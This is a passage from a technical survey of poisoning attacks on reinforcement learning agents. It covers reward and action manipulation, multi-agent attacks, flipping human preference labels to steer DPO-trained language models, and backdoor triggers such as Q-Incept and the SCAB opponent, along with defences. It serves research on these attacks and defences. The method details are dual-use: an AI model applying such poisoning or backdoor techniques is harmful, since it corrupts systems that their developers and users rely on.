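The square root in the last row comes from a regret bound that has to hold even in the worst-case environment. Many learners do better when one policy is clearly the best, as UCB does in bandit problems. The combined attack creates such an environment, because following the target policy always earns at least r_min more than departing from it. If a learner's regret there is of order log T, so is the amount of manipulation the attack needs. The √T lower bound applies to an attack that has to work on every learner with good regret, including BARBAR-RL, so it doesn't rule out an attack on UCB-H that needs less manipulation.

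Rangi and colleagues present the failure of attacks that change only rewards or only actions as a difference from bandit problems. This is right for reward changes. In a bandit problem, reporting 0 for every other arm is enough as long as the target arm's reward is above 0, because the choice of arm doesn't affect later states. Attacks that change only actions, however, already fail in bandit problems when the target is the worst arm.

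### Penalties of any size

If reported rewards have no limits, the attacker doesn't need to touch actions at all. For the robot at the junction, reporting −0.8 for a right turn makes it worth −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, less than the 0.2 for turning left. Rangi and colleagues give a black-box rule for choosing such a number without knowing where actions lead:

```
reported reward  =  target action's reward − ε
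                    − (steps left) × (highest reward − lowest reward)
```

Because the attacker doesn't know the transitions, the last term makes the penalty large enough for the worst case, in which departing leads to the highest rewards in the environment and obeying leads to the lowest. The attacker estimates all three rewards from what it observes, using confidence bounds that err on the side of a larger penalty. With exact estimates and ε = 0.1, the rule gives −0.8 for the robot. At the first of ten steps with the same range of rewards, it would give −7.2.

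The total change is again of order √T, with an extra factor of H. This bound is less certain than the one for the combined attack. The proof applies an ordinary regret bound, which assumes a fixed environment, but the victim's environment keeps changing because the reports shift as the attacker's estimates improve.

### Using the first learners to attack the rest

U2, the method in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, learns the transitions first and can then use smaller penalties. It is meant for L learners that train one after another in the same environment, for T steps each. The attacker initially knows neither the environment nor the learners' algorithms, and uses the first few learners to explore the environment.

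During this first phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, and records the true rewards and movements. All actions now have the same average reward, but the learner can't know this, so a learner that reliably finds good policies still has to try every action. Suppose it hardly ever tried one of them. Its experience would look much the same whether that action was slightly better than the rest, so that every good policy had to use it, or slightly worse, so that no good policy could. Whether the learner then used the action or avoided it, it would be wrong in one of these cases.

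Once its estimates are precise enough, the attacker leaves the target actions alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward of every other action. If it knew the environment exactly, the smallest sufficient penalty would be:

```
penalty(s, a)  =  Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ε / (share of time spent in s)
                  or 0 if this is negative
```

The first part cancels any advantage the action has over the target policy. The last part adds a margin, which must be larger in rarely visited states because a choice there has little effect on the total reward. The share of time is calculated for a victim that takes action a in state s and follows the target policy everywhere else. U2 doesn't know the exact values, so it uses the largest penalty that any environment consistent with its data could require.

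The paper measures cost as the average change in reward per step, plus a charge λ for every step off the target policy. Its bound has two parts:

```
average cost  ≤  (k0 / L) × (largest reward + noise allowance + 1 + λ)
                 + (largest exact penalty + m + λ) × (share of steps off target)
```

Here k0 limits the number of learners used for exploration, and m is the excess penalty the attacker will accept. Since k0 grows only like log L, the first part vanishes as the number of learners grows. The second part shrinks as each learner trains longer.

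However, the number of explorers can be enormous. With ten states, five actions, a thousand learners, γ = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the formula for k0 requires about 19 billion samples of every action in every state. This assumes a reward range of 1, noise of σ = 1 and p = 0.05. The learners must also be close to optimal. If the least visited state takes up 1 per cent of the time, each learner must be likely to find a policy whose total reward is within about 0.0035 of the best.

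Rangi and colleagues point out that U2 falsifies every reward during exploration, which takes an amount of manipulation proportional to T for each explorer. Their own reward attack has no such phase and works on a single learner. U2 suits an attacker who expects many learners and wants to keep later penalties small. An attacker who already has recordings of other learners' normal behaviour can skip exploration.

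### A simple penalty for deep learners

Both methods keep estimates for every state and action, which is impossible when a neural network learns from continuous readings. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without estimates. Their adaptive target attack reports

```
true reward − Δ × d(a, π†(s))
```

where d is the distance between the victim's action and the target action, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. For a short list of actions, d is simply 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. The attacker stores the target policy, picks a value for Δ, and needs no memory of past steps.

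The guarantee relies on an assumption about learners, not on a regret bound. It assumes that an efficient learner, in an environment it can handle, keeps its average distance from the best actions below some small δ, except with probability p. If the target policy is the best one after the penalties, the victim's average distance from it is at most δ + p, and the average change in reward is at most Δ × (δ + p). The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), keeps this assumption. Whether real learners satisfy it is an empirical question.

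The 2023 experiments used randomly generated, half-trained and expert target policies. The table shows the average distance from the target policy during training, first without the attack and then with it. Acrobot and CartPole are swinging and balancing tasks with a few discrete actions, while Hopper and Walker2d are simulated legged robots.

| Task | Δ | Random target | Half-trained target | Expert target |
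|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack brought the victim closer to the target in every case, but on Walker2d with a half-trained target it closed only about a third of the distance. Random targets were the easiest to teach, perhaps because a randomly generated network gives nearly the same action in every state, which would be simple to copy.

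CartPole is a poor example of the limited attack budget that Xu and Singh describe. With the expert target, the victim was off target in 24 per cent of steps, so the attacker changed the reward by an average of 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 per step, when the normal reward is 1 per step. A reported reward of −4 would also be easy to spot. On Acrobot with a random target, the average change was only 0.1.

For continuous actions, a gradual penalty worked better than a fixed penalty for every action outside a set radius of the target action. The gradual penalty shrinks as the victim's action gets closer to the target, so the victim can learn which way to adjust. Luo and colleagues' oracle attack does not provide this information.

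Xu and Singh also tested an attacker that had to stop when its budget ran out. The victim recovered only slowly, because it rarely retried actions the penalties had made look bad. An attack that also rewarded target actions used up the same budget much sooner, and its effect faded faster. When Δ was too small, the victim sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack, presumably because the penalties did not make the target policy the best one.

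### Which environments resist false rewards

When reports have limits, even the largest permitted penalty may be too small. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. Any environment small enough for a table qualifies, with one feature for each state and action. The test searches for altered rewards that

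```
maximise     ε, the smallest lead in Q-value of the target action over any other
subject to   target actions keep their true rewards
             the altered rewards stay within a size limit
```

The lead and the first condition apply only in states the target policy visits. If the best ε is positive, an attacker who knows the environment can impose the target policy on any learner with sublinear regret, while keeping the growth of total tampering slower than T. If the best ε is zero or negative, no such general attack exists.

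When reports are limited to between 0 and 1, the test gives different results for the two versions of the delivery robot. If a left turn never leads to the dock, the best ε is 0.1 and the attack requires little manipulation. If a left turn leads there one time in ten, the best ε is 0.28 − 0.9 = −0.62.

For Rangi and colleagues' example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. This number also depends on the limits of 0 and 1. The looser size limit in their main theorem would allow a reward of about −1.9 here, low enough for the attack to succeed. They note that the proof also works with other limits, so the test is meaningful only if the defender knows which reports would pass unnoticed.

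A negative result also covers only one standard learner, LSVI-UCB. The proof shows that no attack can force it onto the target policy without a large amount of tampering. Other learners in the same environment might still be vulnerable.

A black-box version of the attack requires total manipulation of order T^(3/4) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 million episodes, that is a million before constants. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the features, that the victim plans optimistically with a learned model, and that a first phase of about √T episodes succeeds. If the attacker's calculation fails partway through, the environment isn't necessarily safe, because a different attack might work.

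Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to three simulated control tasks, for which they trained networks to find approximately linear features. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust representations and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Test predicts "vulnerable": victim learned the target | Test predicts "robust": victim did not |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
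| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, though the attack succeeded on 7 to 12 per cent of the representations classified as robust. More seriously, the same task could be classified as vulnerable after one training run and robust after another. The test result describes the learned features, so an engineer can't use it to declare a physical robot safe. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to the original environment, although in their conclusion they write of predicting attacks there.

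### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, an attacker who controls one agent can use its behaviour to influence what another learns, without intercepting anything. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack with two agents. In its example, the victim earns 1 for matching the other agent's choice between two options, and a smaller amount r for doing nothing. The attacker's best way to teach the victim to do nothing is to choose at random, which makes matching worth 0.5 on average. The attack therefore works only if r is above 0.5, whereas an attacker who could change rewards freely would raise r. Deciding whether this indirect attack is possible is NP-hard in general.

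*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) returns to an attacker who sits between the agents and the environment and can change any agent's action or reward. The agents are looking for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The attacker has to make its target policy the only equilibrium.

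Neither changing actions nor changing rewards is always enough on its own. Suppose two agents play a game with a single move, where each receives a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. Every combination of actions gives at least 0.1, so swapping actions can't push the apparent reward for cooperating below the 0.1 that each agent gets when both defect. The attacker could raise the apparent reward for defecting by sometimes changing it to cooperation, but would have to do so forever.

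The counterexample for rewards adds a second move. If both agents defect at first, they reach a poor state 90 per cent of the time and a rich one 10 per cent of the time. Any other combination reverses these odds. When both defect again, each earns 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the rich one. Following the target policy earns 0.38 in total, but an agent that cooperates at the first move gets 0.82 even if the attacker reports 0 for that move. This example works without a rule that bars the attacker from interfering with target actions. The target policy regularly reaches the rich state, so an attacker who falsified the reward there would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

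Changing actions alone works if some combination of actions is worse than the target for every agent. No such combination exists when one agent's gain is always another's loss. When one does exist, the attacker replaces the agents' actions with it more often as more agents depart from the target. With two agents, it does this a quarter of the time if one departs and half the time if both do, so each agent has its own reason to follow the target.

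The cost bound for this attack also requires the smallest gap at each step to be at least the sum of the largest gaps at all later steps. In a ten-step episode, the gap at the first step must therefore be at least 256 times the gap at the last. Since the total reward in an episode is at most 10, the last gap can't exceed about 0.04.

The mixed attack avoids these conditions. It replaces the action of each agent that departs with that agent's target action and reports a reward of 0 to that agent alone. The environment always receives the full target combination, so an agent that obeys gets its usual reward whatever the others choose. Obeying is then the best choice for each agent separately. With m agents, the bounds on the average cost are:

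```
action changes alone:   2 × m³ × R(T) / Δ_min
mixed attack:           2 × m × R(T) / R_min
```

R_min is the lowest average reward that any agent earns from the target policy. For three agents, the factors in front of R(T) are 54 and 6. In simulations of the two-move game over ten million episodes, only the mixed attack kept cost and loss sublinear when the target was for both agents to defect in every state. All three attacks kept them sublinear when the target was to cooperate in two of the three states.

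Planning an attack on each agent separately can lead an attacker to change rewards unnecessarily. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with recorded data in which the target action already gives each agent a reward 1 higher than the alternative, whatever the other agent does. An attacker who considers both agents together therefore changes nothing. If the attacker ignores the other agent, the target action appears to give 3 or 1 and the alternative 2 or 0. Because these ranges overlap, the attacker changes rewards that could have been left alone.

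Liu and Lai also consider an attacker who has a goal but doesn't know which policy would achieve it. For the first K^(2/3) of K episodes, the attacker overrides every agent's action to explore the environment, and tells every agent at every step that its reward is 1. If K is ten million, this phase lasts about 46,000 episodes. The attacker then picks the best policy it has found and switches to the mixed attack. Against V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns on its own, cost and loss are both of order K^(2/3).

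The experiments used three simulated robots that collect cans and manage their batteries. In one test, the attacker wanted the first robot to earn as much as possible, and in another it wanted the other two to earn as little as possible. The attacker did nearly as well as one that knew the right target policy from the start. The second goal can't be fully met, because the bound requires R_min to be above 0, so the attacker has to leave every robot some reward for obeying, including the two it wants to harm.

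## Altered actions in recorded data and hidden triggers

A learner that gathers its own experience gives an attacker many chances to interfere, but it also keeps collecting new evidence that the attacker must counter. In offline reinforcement learning, the attacker edits the recorded data once, before training starts, and the learner can't retry an action to check what it really does.

### Finding the actions that matter

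He and colleagues' method, the Shapley Action-Poisoning Attack (SAPA), works on recordings that contain no rewards, such as a log of what human drivers saw and did. As a substitute for rewards, He and colleagues train a network F to recognise expert behaviour from a small set of examples:

```
minimise   average of −log F(s, a)         over the expert examples
           + average of −log(1 − F(s, a))  over the recording
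```

F ends up close to 0 for actions an expert would not take. If half of the recording is expert behaviour, the ideal F is only about 0.67 for expert actions instead of 1, but that is still higher than its value for other actions.

The score of a single step doesn't show how much the step matters, because the step's effects may come later. SAPA therefore uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the steps of an episode, and the winnings are the episode's total score. A step's value is how much learning about that step changes the expected total, averaged over every order in which one could learn about the steps.

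Suppose a robot opens a door and then walks through it. The expected total is 1 with no information, 5 if we know only that the robot opened the door, and 6 if we know that it walked through, since the door must then have been open. If we learn about the door first, it adds 4 and the walk then adds 1. If we learn about the walk first, it adds 5 and the door then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, opening the door adds 2 and walking through adds 3.

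The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as episodes get longer. In an episode of 31 steps, each step requires considering over a billion sets of the other steps. He and colleagues mention a less compute-intensive calculation as future work and don't say what approximation they used.

The last component is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate actions like those in the recording for a given state and Shapley value. The attacker uses it to replace the most influential actions, presumably by giving it a low Shapley value as input, though the paper doesn't specify this.

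He and colleagues poisoned recordings of three simulated walking robots and attacked five offline algorithms, but they report results for only four. Their table compares SAPA with choosing steps at random or by advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action in that state. The advantage-based method has access to the rewards.

| Robot and learner | No poisoning | Random steps | Steps chosen by advantage | SAPA |
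|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| HalfCheetah, CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| Hopper, CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper, IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Walker2d, DT | 107.7 | 53.7 | 29.7 | 27.6 |

On average, the score falls from 100 to 41 with randomly chosen steps and to 24 with SAPA, so random selection alone produces about three quarters of SAPA's drop. Choosing steps carefully matters most on Walker2d and hardly at all for HalfCheetah with BCQ. SAPA's lead over the advantage-based method is small compared with the spread between runs, and with CQL on HalfCheetah it comes second. Its main contribution is matching that method without seeing any rewards. When He and colleagues computed advantages from F instead of true rewards, the average score fell only to 33.

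The paper, a three-page extended abstract, doesn't report what share of the actions the attacker replaced. The damage from random replacement would be unsurprising if that share was half, but at 1 per cent it would show that offline learners are extremely fragile. Its abstract mentions a proof that SAPA can push performance below a chosen threshold, but the paper doesn't include the theorem.

### From a low score to a chosen policy

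SAPA makes a robot walk badly, but the attacker doesn't choose what the robot does instead. To impose a policy, the attacker has to make the target action look best, and can do this by relabelling recorded actions.

An attacker who wants the cart to stay put at positions 1 and 2 of its three-position track can swap the labels "right" and "stay" in every recorded step from those positions. In the edited data, "stay" moves the cart right and "right" leaves it in place. A controller trained on this data chooses "stay", and the real cart doesn't move.

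This is the exchange attack that Liu and Lai rejected for online learning because the attacker has to keep swapping actions indefinitely and the cart still earns its full reward. Neither objection applies here, because the attacker edits the recording only once and nobody changes "stay" back to "right" after deployment. The attack can even impose the worst action in a state, such as staying at position 1. But it may require many edits, because the relabelled records have to outweigh any unaltered ones that remain.

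### Flipping people's preferences

Developers often train language models on recorded human judgements, in which a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to give the preferred answers a higher probability. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who wants the trained model to follow a target policy but can only reverse some of these marks.

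They assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(ψ·θ). The vector ψ, of length at most 1, describes the prompt and answer by fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights θ. Flipping a label then has the same effect on the gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) whatever the current weights are.

To see why, suppose the model already agrees with a label with probability 0.8. The label pulls the weights with strength 0.2, and the reversed label would pull the other way with strength 0.8, a total change of 1. If the model agrees with probability 0.6, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6, which again add up to 1. The attacker can therefore calculate every label's effect in advance and look for a set that adds up to the right amount:

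```
flip as few labels as possible, such that
    length of ( g + sum of v_i over the flipped labels )  ≤  ε

g    =  gradient of the original training loss at the target policy's weights
v_i  =  o_i × β × ( features of answer 1 − features of answer 2 )
```

Here o_i is 1 if the person preferred answer 1 and −1 otherwise, β is a DPO setting, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. At the target weights, the training loss on the original data has gradient g, which the label flips have to cancel. The loss has a single minimum, so training ends at the target weights if the flips cancel g exactly.

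Each v_i has a length of at most 2β, which gives a lower bound:

```
number of flips  ≥  ( length of g − ε ) / (2β)
```

With β = 0.1, a g of length 20 and no permitted error, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. Lowering β isn't a dependable defence. It weakens each flip, as Yang and colleagues note, but it also shrinks most of g, because g adds up the pulls of the honest labels. For the same reason, g usually grows with the dataset if most comparisons oppose the target, and the number of flips needed grows in proportion. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for attackers who add false comparisons instead of flipping existing ones.

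They also give a condition that rules out every attack with K flips:

```
( length of g − ε )²  >  B² × ( K + μ × K × (K − 1) )
```

B is the length of the longest v_i, and μ measures how closely the most similar pair of them line up, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for parallel. In a random sample from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, μ was 0.807, so with B = 1, ten flips could cancel a g of length up to 9.1. In a sample that Yang and colleagues selected for diversity, μ was 0.263, which lowers the limit to 5.8. Diverse data therefore limit what a few flips can do. If the attacker's condition fails, an attack may not be possible.

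Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, so the paper gives two approximate methods. One turns the search into a problem about points on a lattice. The other is greedy and repeatedly flips the label whose effect best matches the remaining part of g. The greedy method is more accurate on diverse data, because it is less likely to mistake one label for another. As printed, its rule does not distinguish effects towards the target from effects away from it, so it can also choose flips that increase the distance from the target.

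In their experiments, Yang and colleagues planted a solution in advance by picking labels at random, calculating the result of flipping them, and using that result as the target. With 7 planted flips among 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one about 5,000 times faster. This shows that the search works when a small solution exists, but not how often one exists for a target an attacker would want. The theory also doesn't apply directly to whole language models. In a neural network, a label's effect changes with the weights, so an attacker who makes the gradient zero at the target can't be sure that training will end there.

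### Why bounded rewards defeated earlier backdoors

Most backdoor attackers want the agent to take a single target action whenever the trigger appears. In Atari games, the trigger could be a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. Earlier attacks inserted the trigger into some training observations, then gave the agent a large reward for the target action and a large penalty for any other.

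Rathbun and colleagues point out that such rewards are easy to remove, because many training programs clip or rescale rewards to a fixed range. Two earlier attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, produced rewards from about −5 to +6 in the game Q*bert, where rewards otherwise lie between 0 and 1. TrojDRL uses fixed rewards and sometimes forces the agent to take the target action, while SleeperNets calculates how large each reward has to be.

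As with the delivery robot, bounded rewards may be too small to outweigh later rewards. Rathbun and colleagues prove this with an example. From the starting state, the target action ends the episode with no reward, while the alternative earns 1 at every later step forever. With γ = 0.9, the alternative is worth 9. The table shows what the agent learns when it sees the trigger.

| Attack | Target action | Alternative |
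|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| Rewards changed within 0 to 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with forced target actions | 1 | 9 |
| Inception | 10 | 9 |

Forcing the target action doesn't help, because the agent then experiences the action's true consequences more often and learns more precisely that the action is bad. With γ = 0.99, the alternative is worth 99, so the bounded bonus of 1 makes even less difference.

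### Changing what the agent seems to have done

The inception attack gives the target action credit for a good action's results. Rathbun and colleagues' practical version, Q-Incept, edits each batch of experience before the victim trains on it:

1. The attacker's own Q-network rates each action against the average the agent could expect. The attacker selects a small share of the steps, favouring those with very good or very bad ratings.
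2. At each selected step, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation. If the action was good, the attacker relabels it as the target action.
3. The attacker sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the record now shows the target action, and to the lowest otherwise.
4. The attacker adjusts the previous step's reward to compensate. With γ = 0.9, raising a reward from 0.2 to 1 means lowering the one before it by 0.72, as far as the limits allow.

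In the example, the agent took the alternative and then earned 1 at every step, but the record shows that it saw the trigger and took the target action. The target action therefore seems to be worth 9 plus a bonus of 1. Rathbun's attacker changes the record after events have run normally, unlike Liu and Lai's, which changes what happens and leaves the record of the choice alone.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of the attack. First, the target action is the best one in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows. Second, a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the altered environment if and only if it is optimal in the original environment. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore take the target action whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise perform its task as well as it would have without the attack.

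The first guarantee is slightly weaker than it sounds. In the idealised version, the attacker changes a reward r according to the reward p at the previous step, with L and U as the lowest and highest possible rewards:

```
target action:       min( r + (p − L)/γ,  U )
any other action:    max( r − (U − p)/γ,  L )
```

The proof leaves out the limits U and L. If p and r are both at the minimum, the formula adds nothing for the target action and can't subtract anything from the others, so the target action only ties with the best one. This would happen often in a task that gives a reward only at the end. Q-Incept avoids the tie by always using the highest or lowest reward, but then it can't always compensate fully at the previous step.

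### Seven tasks under the same limits

Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks on seven tasks with PPO as the learner, and kept every altered reward within the range already seen. The percentages measure how often the agent took the target action when the trigger appeared, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100 | 55.6 | 22.5 |
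| Frogger | 0.3% | 100 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Robotic car | 0.1% | 100 | 87.0 | 54.0 |
| Network defence (CAGE-2) | 1% | 93.2 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Merging onto a highway | 10% | 61.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The older attacks still work on Breakout, where standing still for a moment rarely matters. They fail where a wrong move has serious consequences, as the counterexample suggests. On Q*bert, Q-Incept reached 98.3 per cent with 0.03 per cent of the steps altered, or about 4,500 in 15 million. With 0.01 per cent altered, it reached 21.1 per cent.

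Without relabelling, the attack on CAGE-2 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, even with the same choice of steps and the same reward changes. The highway task was hard to attack mainly because training lasts only 100,000 steps, which gives the attacker's Q-network little time to learn. Success rose to 93.4 per cent when the attacker started with a fully trained network.

The poisoned agents also still did their normal task well when the trigger was absent. On Q*bert, an agent using another algorithm, DQN, scored 14,092 without the trigger after an attack on 0.5 per cent of its data, compared with 13,724 for an unpoisoned agent. In two of the seven tasks, however, Rathbun and colleagues added an extra input to serve as the trigger, set to 1 when the trigger was present and 0 otherwise. A real attacker would have to hide the trigger among the readings a robot already has, and the agent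 could find that trigger harder to learn.

### Choosing the trigger itself

In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make the trigger more effective by optimising when it first appears, which sensor reading it changes and what value it sets. They introduce it once a statistical test on recent scores indicates that the victim's performance has stopped improving. In their test on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using triggers from the start kept normal performance near zero throughout training. They choose the sensor reading with the largest average Shapley value, which here measures the reading's influence on the policy's output. They use gradients to search for the trigger value that makes the target action most likely.

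This search requires gradients through the victim's policy network, although under the stated threat model the attacker does not know the network's structure. During training, TooBadRL also forces some target actions and raises their reward, for example to the highest seen before the attack began. Rathbun and colleagues proved that this combination can fail, but a better trigger may still help in environments where it works.

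Over nine control tasks, TooBadRL's average success rate was 94 per cent against PPO, and 78 and 63 per cent against the related algorithms TRPO and A2C. TrojDRL averaged 77 per cent against PPO. The comparison varies by task, and on Lunar Lander with PPO one rival attack reached 98 per cent, compared with TooBadRL's 87. For the Pendulum task with PPO, the paper gives a success rate of 97.1 per cent in its introduction but 89.9 in its results table.

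### An opponent that loses on purpose

All these backdoor attackers alter the victim's training data or its actions. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB) attack, which alters neither. Developers sometimes download a finished agent for their own to practise against, and SCAB is hidden in such an opponent, which makes only legal moves and does not tamper with the environment's rewards.

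The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps as a trigger. If the victim then also stands still for four steps, the opponent deliberately plays badly until it has given away a set amount of reward, then returns to playing to win. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fists, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. A separate network infers the victim's moves from the screen with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, so the opponent needs no access to the victim's program.

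Bounded rewards don't prevent this attack, because the opponent affects what happens to the victim later, not just its next reward. Q-Incept makes good results appear to follow the target action, while SCAB's opponent makes them actually follow it, but only during training. After deployment, an opponent that knows the trigger stands still, waits for the victim to freeze, and then beats it.

*Fox in the Henhouse* reports headline figures of 3 per cent corrupted data, a peak success rate above 90 per cent and an 80 per cent fall in the victim's returns, all under the most favourable conditions. The table shows victims trained with PPO, using either a convolutional network (CNN) or an LSTM, a network with a longer memory. The last two columns give results for an opponent that spends 10 or 30 per cent of its steps on the trigger.

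| Game and network | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Only Boxing with an LSTM passes 90 per cent. Its return falls by 84 per cent when the opponent stands still for almost a third of the game, but by only 18 per cent when the opponent does so for 10 per cent of the game. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer memory helps the victim connect standing still with the reward that comes later. Simple patterns are also easier to plant. In Pong, with three-step patterns, the victim learned to repeat a single move in response to the trigger 62 to 67 per cent of the time, but learned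 mixed sequences only 22 to 24 per cent of the time.

As the algorithm is written, the 3 per cent is the chance of starting a trigger at each normal step, not a share of the data. An opponent would then spend about a tenth of its steps on trigger moves and further steps on losing deliberately.

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the victim's training looks normal. In Pong with a CNN, a victim trained at the 3 per cent setting scored 15.3 against an ordinary opponent, compared with 18.9 for an unpoisoned agent. Their detailed comparison of training statistics uses the 1 per cent setting, and even there the average game of Surround lasted 1,837 steps instead of 1,241. A developer could see the difference after training a clean agent on the same game, but might not notice it otherwise.

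The attack also worked in a continuous pushing game, where the trigger succeeded 78 per cent of the time at the 3 per cent setting. In a team game, the attacker posed as a teammate that punished the victim for not freezing, and succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

### What each attacker must control

| Attack | Before or during training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| SAPA | Recorded actions; a few expert examples | Nothing |
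| Preference flipping | Existing labels; knowledge of the features and training settings | Nothing |
| Q-Incept | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Ability to show the trigger |
| TooBadRL | Observations, rewards and some executed actions; gradients of the policy | Ability to show the trigger |
| SCAB | The moves of a training opponent or teammate | A player who knows the trigger |

SCAB needs the least access, but it works only when the victim trains with other agents and the victim's developer chooses the attacker's agent as one of them. The downloaded agent also can't be a plain neural network, because it has to keep track of its reward and switch between behaviours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a developer who inspects the code could find the extra logic.

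Defenders have had little success against the backdoors so far. Rathbun and colleagues tested state sanitisation, which compares each observation with clean examples and removes whatever doesn't fit their main patterns. At a suitable setting, it cut Q-Incept's success rate on Q*bert to 18 per cent with little loss of normal performance. But sanitisation left a large trace of the trigger in the corner of the image. An attacker with clean examples could run the same procedure, train the victim to respond to that trace, and show the original trigger after deployment. Against this version of the attack, every setting either failed to stop it or ruined the agent's play. Li and colleagues report that their optimised triggers also resisted common methods of detection and removal.

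Liu and colleagues retrained a poisoned Surround victim against ordinary opponents. After 128,000 extra steps, the trigger's success rate fell from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent, and the victim's return under heavy triggering rose from 0.7 to 3.1, still far below its normal 9.4. Ordinary opponents probably stand still for four steps too rarely for the victim to learn a better response. Training against a varied group of opponents from the beginning didn't prevent the backdoor either if the group included the attacker's agent.

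## Defences against altered actions

If an attacker changes a robot's commands on their way to the motors, its owner can train a policy that copes with wrong moves or add a safeguard that checks commands just before they reach the motors. Cleaning observations and retraining, the remedies tried against backdoors, don't help against this attack. An agent that is still learning instead needs an algorithm that learns correctly even when some of its experience is false.

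### Planning for wrong moves

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe two ways in which an action can go wrong. With a for the victim's action, ā for an adversary's, and α between 0 and 1:

```
probabilistic model:   the environment receives  a  with probability 1 − α

ā  with probability α
noisy model:           the environment receives  (1 − α) × a + α × ā
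```

In both models, the victim looks for the policy with the highest value against an adversary that chooses ā to minimize the total reward. The probabilistic model resembles an occasional hard shove, and the noisy model resembles a steady force, such as extra weight on a robot.

Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge in three steps for a reward of 1, or take a road for a reward of 0.8. One wrong move on the bridge makes the robot fall and earn nothing, while wrong moves on the road do no harm. The ordinary policy takes the bridge. In the probabilistic model with α = 0.1, the robot has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of getting across, so the robust policy takes the road. The robust policy switches from the bridge to the road at an α of about 0.07. When nobody interferes, taking the road earns 0.2 less per trip than taking the bridge.

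In the noisy model, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a robot is heading for a post and steers with a command from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Its reward is the size of the command that reaches the wheels, in either direction. With α = 0.4, a robot that always steers hard right gets only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if the adversary steers hard left. A robot that picks hard left or hard right with equal probability gets 0.6 on average, whatever the adversary adds. Tessler and colleagues prove that randomising can be necessary in this model but never is in the probabilistic one. Randomising helps here only because their adversary doesn't see which action the robot picked. Lee and colleagues' attackers see the action before they alter it, and would hold this robot to 0.2 under either policy.

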